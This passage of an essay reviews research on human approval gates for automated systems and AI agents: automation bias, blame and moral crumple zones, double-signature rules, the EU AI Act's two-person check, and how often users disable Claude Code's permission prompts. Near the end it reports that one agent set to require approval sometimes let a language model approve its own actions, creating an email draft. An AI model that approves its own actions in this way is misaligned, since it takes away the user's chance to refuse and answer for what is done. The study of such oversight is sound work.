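*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. This is the best support for the incentive argument, at least where a manager asks about accuracy and not just about how many invoices the clerk cleared.

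The result didn't fully carry over to professionals. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance. Whether people felt accountable did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), reports two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors.

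Nobody assigned the feeling of accountability at random, so conscientiousness may explain why some pilots both felt accountable and checked their instruments. The attempt to influence the pilots may have failed because they already answer for their passengers' safety, and a little extra pressure from a researcher may not add much. Someone who approves shell commands all day may start out feeling far less responsible and have more room to improve.

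### When people do push back

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. These may often be the same people using the same agent, so a general habit of deferring to machines can't explain the difference.

A plan is probably easier to judge than an individual command. It describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user understands, and it arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy. A command may be one obscure step in a job the user is impatient to finish. But users often reject a plan just because they want something different, such as another design for a web page, and a user who objects to the design might still overlook the step that deletes the database. The 39 per cent rejection rate shows that people are willing to say no to a plan, but neither it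 nor the 3 per cent rate measures how often they catch the actions they should refuse.

Catch rates also vary widely. In Yan's permission experiment with 113 people, those who approved each action refused about 60 per cent of the actions that overreached, more than four times the 13.6 per cent among Anthropic's testers. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the bad actions were different, but the higher one shows that 13.6 per cent isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

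*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides better evidence of people overruling a machine. It studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the county's records. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

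The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the software wrong information about some families, so workers had been seeing wrong scores, though most of the errors were small. Creating these errors for an experiment would have been unethical, but because they had already happened, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and see what workers had done with the wrong ones.

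The workers did not follow the scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, and to about 30 per cent of the others. They also resisted some scores that were too high, investigating 57 per cent of the cases that the software had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all the cases it marked as mandatory.

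The recalculated score is only a model's estimate, so the workers' agreement with it doesn't prove that they were right. The outcomes of the investigations are more persuasive. In the same middle band, the county provided services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases. The workers had evidently noticed something real about these families that the displayed scores left out.

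Bad scores still influenced them. They investigated more than half of the cases that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Outside the highest scores, they were much better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the conditions, so they can only suggest why the workers did so well. The workers knew what the caller had said, and they had the access and time to check the county's own records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to judge cases before the software existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

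A clerk who sees a name and an amount has none of these advantages, and neither does a programmer who sees one line of code and two buttons. How often people refuse may matter just as much. The call workers declined to investigate about 55 per cent of cases, so "no" was an ordinary answer, whereas someone who refuses 3 requests in 100 has to interrupt a routine each time.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

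Reviewers may also miss errors because their employer gives them no chance to look for them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents and former employees, Cigna's software compared each diagnosis with a list of acceptable tests and treatments and picked out the claims that didn't match. Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches, without opening the patients' files.

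Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that time. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases each had handled.

The machine's proposed action here was to refuse payment, so a doctor had to stop the rejection to catch a mistake. Cigna refused to pay for a 350-dollar blood test that had confirmed vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found that the test was justified, and Cigna eventually paid. One company document estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal.

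Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It called the claim that its doctors could reject claims without examining them "incorrect". It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. It declined to answer further questions.

The speed of the rejections doesn't show how many were wrong. The software may have been right about most of them, and van Terheyden's case can't show otherwise. But if the former employees' account is accurate, automation bias has little to do with any errors the doctors missed, because a doctor who is sceptical of the software can still miss an error that is visible only in a file she never opens.

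Former executives told the reporters that processing a rejection in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay claims for inexpensive tests. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months.

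## Does the person who approves carry the responsibility or only the blame?

The Cigna doctor who signed 121,000 rejections in two months is on record as having decided every one of them. If some were wrong, it may be fair to blame her for them, which is what being morally responsible means. She may also feel responsible, and other people may blame her whether or not it is fair. Being responsible, feeling responsible and being blamed usually go together, but they don't have to. If a friend crashes a borrowed car because its brakes fail, the owner may feel terrible even though she had good reason to think the brakes were sound and did nothing wrong, while the mechanic who skipped the brake test may feel no guilt and never be blamed.

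An approval gate can change each of these separately. The incentive argument works only if the approver feels responsible, or at least expects blame, because otherwise she has less reason to check. People who hope the gate will close a responsibility gap need her to actually be responsible. A company that only wants someone to blame doesn't need her to feel responsible, expect blame or be responsible.

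### What makes people feel responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible for a machine's failure. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as dangerous weather. Thirty seconds into a video of the flight, a sound signalled the problem. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

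A simulated AI assistant greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine situations, the remaining actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

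People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. Those last three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so having a second action mattered much more than having four more after that. People with one action also felt they had less influence over the crash and less knowledge of it.

In the first nine situations, the one-action group saved the drone more often than any other group. The other groups again showed no significant differences. This is awkward for designers because the only restriction that improved safety also made people feel less responsible. Cutting the choice from six actions to two didn't noticeably reduce people's sense of responsibility or help save the drone.

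Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash. Participants with six actions had no more power to save the drone than participants with one, so if responsibility requires control, the groups were equally blameless for the crash. They still felt responsible to different degrees, so their feelings were a poor guide to their actual responsibility. Perhaps people who have picked one of several actions wonder about the others, or perhaps people with more choice had made more mistakes in earlier rounds and remembered them when they answered.

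Faas and colleagues worry that designers will exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which give an overseer options but no real influence. An accounts program could let a clerk choose between "approve now" and "approve at noon". She might feel more responsible for the payment than if she had only one button, but she still couldn't stop it.

Participants hardly ever rejected all the actions. One passage in the paper gives 50 such decisions out of 2,800, 22 of them from the one-action group, and another gives 44. Both are below 2 per cent. Rejecting everything left the drone in the same trouble as before, so a participant who wanted to prevent a crash had little reason to do it. Refusing a payment at a working approval gate, by contrast, does stop the payment. The low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that people approve whatever a machine proposes.

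A clerk who can approve or refuse is therefore closer to the two-action group, as long as she can really refuse. If her manager complains every time she refuses and the same payment comes back the next morning, she is closer to the one-action group.

The one-action group felt less responsible but did not clearly shift that responsibility to the developer or the AI. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. For the AI, the detailed results show a difference between the one-action and six-action groups, although the paper's summary reports no change. Participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. This concerns Faas and colleagues because most philosophical accounts deny that a computer program can be morally responsible. An overseer who thinks the AI shares moral responsibility may assume that its recommendation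 already accounts for moral considerations.

The participants were not experts, and no real drone was at risk. A clerk who has handled a supplier's account for years may feel responsible for it even if the software gives her little to decide.

### Feeling like the author of an action

Psychologists also study a more basic feeling called the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their outcomes. One way to measure it relies on an illusion called temporal binding, in which the time between an action and its effect tends to seem shorter when people act voluntarily. Researchers can measure this illusion without asking anyone about guilt or responsibility.

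*Neural correlates of the sense of agency* used this measure on people who could give a victim a mild electric shock, sometimes freely and sometimes under orders. The participants were 19 military officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. Their sense of agency was lower when they followed orders. The experiment didn't involve AI, and an agent's proposal is not an order. But a manager's instruction to clear the whole queue by five o'clock is close to an order, and a clerk who follows it may feel that the approvals are hardly her own.

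People also seem to assign less responsibility to a person when an AI does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI's involvement was low, moderate or high. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of human responsibility fell from 5.56 with low AI involvement to 3.87 with high involvement, while the rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

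The scenarios also gave the human different amounts of authority, so some of the drop may be reasonable. It makes sense to hold someone less responsible for a decision she had less power to make. The AI's rating rose by 2.77 points while the human's fell by 1.69. This suggests the readers weren't dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two, although ratings like these are too rough to prove it.

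Some people may even use an AI because it makes them feel less responsible. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because they would otherwise have felt worse about keeping the money. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have decided to give less before involving it. Still, the clerk may not be the only one tempted to let the agent take the responsibility, since a finance director who dislikes making unpopular payment decisions has a similar reason to hand them to software.

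None of this actually makes anyone less responsible. If feeling less responsible were an excuse, a clerk who never worried about her approvals would have a better excuse than one who did. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse harmful outcomes by saying that "the system decided".

### The driver in the Uber test car

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, and the nearest human operator takes the blame. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator may be the easiest person to see.

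Elish's main recent example is a death in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle. The safety driver behind the wheel was there to watch the system and take over in an emergency, but a video showed her looking down until just before the impact. Police later said she had been streaming a television show.

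Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board described serious problems with the software, which had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber's self-driving mode also disabled the car's original safety features, which would probably have braked in time. The driver had not made these design decisions.

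In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years' probation.

She had a brake pedal under her foot, so it isn't obvious that she had too little control to deserve the blame. Elish answers that people are bad at supervising a machine that does nearly all the driving, because they become less alert and then have to take over at the worst moment. A company that relies on her to take over should expect her to fail sometimes.

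But a driver who streams a television show has stopped trying to watch the road, which is different from trying and losing concentration after three hours. Most people can't concentrate that way for long. The Uber driver probably deserved some of the blame, but she could still have been a crumple zone for the rest if blaming her kept people from asking who had disabled the brakes.

She also never approved the car's individual actions. The car kept going unless she intervened, so she had something closer to a veto than an approval gate. Elish also gives an example of an approval gate. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal.

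A driver who must approve each lane change has more control than the Uber driver had, because the car stays in its lane if she does nothing. Requiring approval also makes a person easier to blame. Investigators had to use video to work out what the Uber driver had failed to do, whereas the name of a clerk who approves an action is already in the log.

The nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could tell the machine had malfunctioned only from the patients' reports of pain. The public also learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief gave his opinion before anyone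 had properly examined the software.

Experiments on blame have also had mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver who caused an equally serious one. In another study, people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and they put more blame on the designers. A company may therefore be wrong to expect that the public will always blame its clerk.

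### Who else benefits from having an approver?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He says policymakers assume, without checking, that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. If they can't, the requirement gives a flawed tool undeserved legitimacy. When critics point out the tool's errors, the agency can reply that a person will catch them. When the person doesn't, she takes the blame instead of the people who built the tool and chose to use it.

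One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from face-recognition software. Green accepts that the officers were at fault, but their mistakes don't explain why the department used the software or what it expected officers to do about false matches.

His argument about legitimacy depends partly on how many errors the reviewers catch. The agency's reply would be a good one if they caught nearly all of them, but it is false reassurance if they catch as few as Anthropic's testers did. The argument also assumes that requiring review makes people more willing to use a bad tool. That may often be true, but Michigan's unemployment agency ran MIDAS without human involvement, so the lack of a reviewer doesn't always stop an agency. When an agency would have used the tool anyway, even a reviewer who catches only a few errors might do some good.

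Green's worry would apply to the accounts department if the finance director told the board that a person approves every payment and the board asked no more questions. The board might have refused to buy the agent if he had said that the agent ignores changes of bank details and that the clerk's screen doesn't show them.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for a system that would be fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps its decisions. This person is, in the words of the title, liable but not in control. Wagner looks at self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and social media moderation. He adds that laws on fully automated decisions may stop applying once a person rubber-stamps them, which gives a company a reason to add a person even if she changes nothing.

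Wagner proposes criteria for giving the person meaningful influence. Green is less confident that this will work and wants agencies to produce evidence that people can do the oversight before relying on it.

A company can also use the machine to protect the people in charge. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their responsibility by having a technology act for them, so that others don't demand an explanation. The company could tell the unpaid supplier that its system had sent the money to the wrong account, and then tell its board that the clerk had approved the payment. Both statements would be true, but they would leave out the director, who gave the agent access to the bank.

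In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that many approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and users. They also point out that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. The agent may have matched the invoice correctly, the prompt may have shown everything its designer intended, and the clerk may have followed her instructions exactly, yet the thief still has the 48,000 euros. An investigator who assumes that somebody must have broken a rule may blame the clerk for a mistake she didn't make.

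### When the approver really is at fault

These arguments can excuse too much. Some approvers have the time, information and authority to catch a bad action but don't bother, and they still bear some blame even if the system is badly designed.

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* uses the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child has caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, because a child that young can't act on moral principles. We might hold the parent responsible instead. An AI agent can likewise cause damage without being morally responsible for it, and a clerk whose job is to check its payments is a little like the parent. She can be at fault for failing to supervise the agent even though it proposed the payment.

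A duty to supervise is fair only if the person can carry it out, and someone else often decides whether they can. For example, we would judge a babysitter less harshly if the parents had left her with forty toddlers.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a doctor's accountability can't pass to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgement. That seems right, but it only rules out the doctor blaming the tool. It leaves open how to divide the blame between the doctor and the hospital that bought the tool.

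Several people can be fully at fault for the same harm. If two night guards each ignore a fire alarm, neither is less careless because the other ignored it too. Courts may have to divide the cost of the damage between them, but blame doesn't need to add up to a fixed total. The finance director can deserve blame for buying a bad agent without reducing the blame a lazy clerk deserves.

The clerk has a much better excuse if the director's decisions took away her chance to check. In that case he has removed one of the conditions for her being at fault, which is more than sharing the fault with her.

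What most people do in her position is relevant to whether she is at fault, but doesn't settle it. If most drivers texted at the wheel, they would all be at fault, because each could put the phone away. But if most lifeguards missed a swimmer in trouble after six hours without a break, it would make more sense to blame whoever planned the shifts. The 910 testers who approved a dangerous command could be like either group, and we can't tell which without knowing how many would have caught it if they had tried.

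### Eight seconds or an hour

Suppose the company expects the clerk to approve 3,600 payments in an eight-hour day, which gives her eight seconds for each. The permission prompt for the 48,000-euro payment shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the new account number, and she approves it. She had no reason to suspect this payment and no time to open the supplier's file or ring anyone, so she doesn't deserve blame for the theft. If the company punishes her but not the director, she is a moral crumple zone.

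Now suppose the prompt shows a red warning that the account changed on Tuesday. Eight seconds is still too short to find out whether the change is genuine, but long enough to press "hold". If she can hold the payment without getting into trouble, she is at fault for approving it. If her manager has already reprimanded her for holding too many, she is less at fault, though perhaps not entirely innocent when the warning is that clear and the amount that large.

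She may also have known for months that she couldn't check the payments properly. Whether she should have complained depends on how much she could safely say and what her signature was supposed to mean. A temporary clerk who needs the job has a better excuse for keeping quiet than one of Cigna's doctors, because doctors are supposed to exercise their own judgement.

Another clerk has an hour to review the same payment. She sees the red warning, has the supplier's old phone number and can hold the payment as long as she likes. She does a crossword instead of calling the supplier, then approves the payment. She is plainly at fault, no matter how good the agent is or how strict the director is. The director may also be at fault if he knew that the agent ignored changes of bank details and he did nothing about it.

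An hour helps her only if she has a reason to use it. Without the warning, she might not think to ring the supplier. But she could still have opened the file, and with so much money at stake and so much time, it would be reasonable to expect her to.

It is harder to say whether the clerk with the crossword deserves blame for the loss itself. In the earlier invented example, a phone call exposed four frauds in five, so a careful clerk would still have paid one thief in five. If this fraud was one that a call would have missed, her carelessness made no difference to the loss. Usually nobody can find out afterwards what the call would have revealed.

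It should be easier to find out how much time the clerk had, but the log may not show it. If it records only her name and when she clicked, the clerk with eight seconds and the clerk with an hour will look the same. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know when the prompt appeared and how many other prompts were waiting. The company decides whether to keep those details, and it may prefer not to if they would clear the clerk and point to the director.

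## Does adding approvers strengthen responsibility or dilute it?

After a theft that one clerk could have stopped, many companies would start requiring two signatures. Suppose the finance director requires the clerk, and then a colleague in the same department, to approve every payment above 10,000 euros before it goes out. A thief now has to get past two people, but each of them can rely on the other and blame the other if the money disappears.

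### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He rejected two common ways around it, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively.

Companies have the same problem. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped cause it, and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The programmer who wrote the agent's invoice-matching code helped cause the theft but had never heard of this supplier, while the clerk knew the supplier but couldn't change the code. Thompson argues that blaming only the company treats its members as all equally guilty or all innocent, whatever each of them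 did.

People often confuse many hands with diffusion of responsibility, a psychological effect associated with John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which people are less likely to act when others could act instead. In a related effect, social loafing, people who do act put in less effort in a group than they would alone. In one experiment that Skitka describes, people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

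The problem of many hands can arise even when everybody works hard, because the person who knows about a theft may not be the one with the power to stop it. Diffusion of responsibility can occur even when it's easy to say who is at fault. If two clerks both see a red warning about a new account and each leaves the phone call to the other, both are at fault. To fix the first problem, a company has to get information to someone who can use it, but better information won't help two clerks who are each waiting for the other to call.

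### What a second signature is worth

The case for a second approver is that they may catch bad payments the first one misses. If each approver misses 20 per cent of bad payments, and the second is no more likely to miss the ones the first missed than any others, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent.

Two approvers probably won't be independent. Both may see the same screen, trust the same agent and have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose the first misses 20 per cent of bad payments and the second catches only 5 per cent of those, similar to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught after its software check had let them through. Then 19 per cent of the bad payments still go out (0.2 × 0.95).

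A second approver may also change how the first one behaves. The last row of this table assumes that each approver relaxes and catches only half the bad payments, but that their mistakes remain independent.

| Approvers | Bad payments that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One, who misses 20% | 200 |
| Two, independent, each missing 20% | 40 |
| Two, where the second catches 5% of what the first missed | 190 |
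| Two, independent, each missing 50% | 250 |

If the two clerks catch errors independently, each one's catch rate can fall from 80 to about 55 per cent before the pair does worse than one careful person. If the second catches only 5 per cent of the first one's misses, a fall in the first clerk's catch rate from 80 to just under 79 per cent cancels the whole benefit.

A second signatory may give the clerk good reason to check less carefully. In the earlier invented example, a ten-minute phone call to check a payment saved her an average of 4 euros in lost bonuses. If the second signatory would independently catch four in five of the frauds she let through, the call saves her only 80 cents. With a selective gate, where one changed account in 50 is fraudulent, the call's value to her falls from 80 euros to 16, which is still more than the 5 euros her ten minutes are worth to her.

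Adding approvers also delays more genuine payments. If two approvers each wrongly hold 5 per cent of genuine payments, independently of each other, almost 10 per cent of those payments will be delayed.

This assumes that both people must agree. Some companies instead let any one of several managers approve, so that work continues when somebody is on holiday. An impatient colleague, or an agent that keeps trying, can then take a refused payment to the next manager. If three managers each independently refuse 80 per cent of bad payments, a bad payment taken to each in turn has a 49 per cent chance of being approved, compared with 20 per cent if there were only one manager.

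The choice between these rules also affects who can be blamed. Thompson discusses the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which may well be true when any manager can approve. He rejects it because each of the others could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. When both signatures are necessary, the excuse is false, because either person could have stopped the payment alone. The first signatory loses no control when a second signature is required. She may still say she expected her colleague to catch the fraud, and whether that is a decent excuse depends on what she knew about how her colleague worked.

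### Co-pilots and nurses

Giving students a partner was one of the remedies that failed in Skitka's simulated flying task. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had to help watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

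The pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the automated aid's 6 wrong recommendations. If both students in a pair had checked each recommendation independently, and either could have prevented the mistake, the pairs would have followed fewer than 2. With 48 pairs, a difference that large would probably have shown up.

The co-pilots were in a weaker position than a second signatory, though, who can refuse to approve an action. The co-pilots had sums to do and couldn't block anything themselves, so they had to notice the mistake and speak up before the pilot pressed the button. NASA researchers also ran a version with professional pilots and again found automation bias in two-person crews, but they didn't test pilots working alone for comparison.

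Hospitals have far more experience with second checks. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). The nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required it, but rarely independently. Most of these checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse gave the second some idea of what to expect, for example by asking "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

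Westbrook and colleagues found that primed double checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a single nurse checking. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital manager who looked only at the signatures would have thought the policy was working well.

More encouragingly, when nurses did a second check that the rules didn't require, errors were less likely and less serious. Perhaps nurses check properly when they have chosen to, or ask for help when something looks odd. But Westbrook and colleagues didn't randomly assign which doses got a second check, so the nurses may have been more careful or the medicines easier.

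Other research doesn't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only thirteen studies of widely varying quality, ten of them observational. I would draw only a narrow conclusion about approval gates from the children's wards, which is that two people can follow a two-person rule almost perfectly without making two checks.

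### "At least two natural persons"

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require at least two people to approve one kind of decision. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that finds a person's name by comparing a face on CCTV with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

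*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that the rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified. "Separately" presumably means that the second person compares the faces herself instead of countersigning her colleague's answer. However, Article 14 doesn't define the word, and the recital requires little proof of it. One of the two can be the person operating the system, both can work for the same organisation, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Such a record wouldn't necessarily show that the checks were separate, since a log of the nurses' primed checks would also have contained two names.

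If two people work from the same blurred photograph, both can get the match wrong even if each compares it honestly. Separate evidence, such as proof that the suspect was at work in another city, would make the second check much more independent than having another person look at the photograph.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The recital refers only to the "specificities" of these areas, even though a false match there can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Oddly, the rule also doesn't cover a camera that checks fans for banned individuals at a stadium entrance, according to the European Commission's examples, because people actively step in front of the camera and the identification isn't "remote".

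Where the rule does apply, the two people are accountable for the identification but not necessarily for what follows. If a shop wrongly throws a man out, he could ask both of them why they thought the face was his, but he might need to ask a third person why the shop threw him out.

### Five people and one payment

More parties than the two approvers contributed to the 48,000-euro payment. One company developed the language model. A vendor built the accounts agent on top of it, and the agent ignores changes of bank details. The finance director bought the agent and required two signatures. The clerk saw that the account had changed and approved the payment, expecting the second signatory to ring the supplier. He saw her approval, assumed she had already rung, and approved the payment too.

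Nobody rang. If we ask who lost the 48,000 euros, each of the five can point to the other four. Thompson recommends describing the failure more specifically, as when investigators of an oil spill ask who skipped the usual safety precautions instead of who polluted the sea. The same approach gives better questions about the payment:

| Person | What he or she can answer for | What might be a good excuse |
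|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Describing the model's known weaknesses honestly | It had no way to know about this use |
| Vendor | Selling an agent that ignores changed accounts | It warned the buyer clearly and the buyer accepted the risk |
| Finance director | Leaving it unclear who should ring | The vendor hid the weakness |
| Clerk | Approving an account she hadn't checked | Her instructions gave the call to her colleague |
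| Second signatory | Treating an approval as proof of a phone call | His screen told him, wrongly, that someone had rung |

On Thompson's account, the director is responsible even if he didn't foresee this particular mix-up, because he should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. Two busy people each assuming that the other has checked is a very predictable mistake.

Finding these people requires records from before the afternoon of the payment. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes that every model, rule and policy should be traceable from design to decommissioning. Such records would show who wrote the two-signature rule, but not whose job it was to ring.

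### An owner for each decision

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) wants organisations to specify which individuals are responsible for which decisions, and to give those individuals the independence and information they need. For the payment, the director could make the clerk responsible for confirming that the account belongs to the supplier, and the second signatory responsible for confirming that the goods arrived. Neither could then assume that the other had done the job.

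This is a good reply to the objection that approval spreads responsibility too thinly, but two people who check different things no longer back each other up. If the clerk misses 20 per cent of fraudulent accounts, the second signatory's careful check of the delivery note won't reduce that to 4 per cent, because the thief is using a genuine invoice for goods that were delivered. A company that wants the account checked twice has to give each person a separate check of it. The clerk could ring the supplier while her colleague asks the bank who holds the account, and each would answer for their own enquiry.

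Giving someone a duty doesn't guarantee that she feels it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding pilots accountable had no clear effect on how careful they were, and that the pilots tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had never been there. The clerk may likewise sincerely tell her colleague that she checked the account when she didn't, so it would be wise to have her write down whom she spoke to and when.

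Someone also has to be responsible for the arrangement itself. Thompson proposes naming overseers who monitor how an organisation works and change it, or recommend changes, before the next failure. He admits the irony that this means "creating more hands", though with more precisely defined responsibilities. At the company, an internal auditor might plant a few invoices with changed accounts and see whether anybody rings to check. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the person who knows how the accounts department works is probably close to the people in it.

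A named owner can still become a scapegoat. Thompson notes that when a political leader "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers few consequences and the search for other responsible people often stops. In a company, the search could also stop at the clerk. Making her the owner of one decision protects her only if investigators remember that she owned only that decision and also question the director about his.

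They may also have to accept Thompson's concession that the harm an organisation does can exceed what its members deserve blame for, even after investigators have added up every mistake. The clerk skipped a ten-minute phone call, her colleague misread an approval, and the director wrote a vague instruction. None of these mistakes was as serious as the loss of 48,000 euros, which is one reason the company, not the clerk, should bear the cost.

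## What happens when operators skip the stop?

The clerk and her colleague used the approval gate badly, but they did use it. An operator can usually turn off the approval requirement in a system's settings. After a week of complaints about late payments, the finance director might let the agent pay existing suppliers without approval. The 48,000-euro payment would then go out without anyone approving it, because the supplier is an existing one and only its account number is new.

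### Ways to weaken a gate

The director has written a standing rule that is too broad. He could also have turned the approval gate off completely, or let the clerk approve 200 payments with one click, much as Cigna's doctors signed rejections in batches. Or he could have left the settings unchanged and told the clerk to empty the queue by five o'clock.

These choices leave different records. If he switches the gate off or writes a broad rule, the log should show that no person approved the payment, and perhaps who changed the setting. Batches and deadlines fill the log with approvals. An auditor would probably find those approvals more reassuring, even if the clerk had read none of the prompts.

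Sometimes the product skips the stop without notifying anyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that Claude, while set to "Needs approval", sometimes let a language model approve actions. In one case it created an email draft this way. A draft is fairly harmless, but a user can't answer for approving an action she never heard about.

### How many people do it

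The best figures come from Anthropic, which reports that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. About 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some of these commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

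The 62 per cent includes anyone who has ever skipped the stop, so a programmer who once clicked "don't ask again" counts the same as one who hasn't seen a prompt for months. The 25 per cent is a better guide to how much work is done without human approval.

Many of the rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic says that 5 per cent of users allow every shell command and another 43 per cent let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. In practice these permissions are almost equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Some of these users probably thought they were approving only routine requests. It isn't clear whether the percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything. If they are only of those who wrote a rule, about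 half did.

Anthropic published these figures alongside its tester study and had the same commercial interest in them. The figures also combine sensible decisions to skip the stop with reckless ones. A stop protects very little if an agent is working on a spare copy of a project, on a machine with no access to anything else.

### Watching instead of approving

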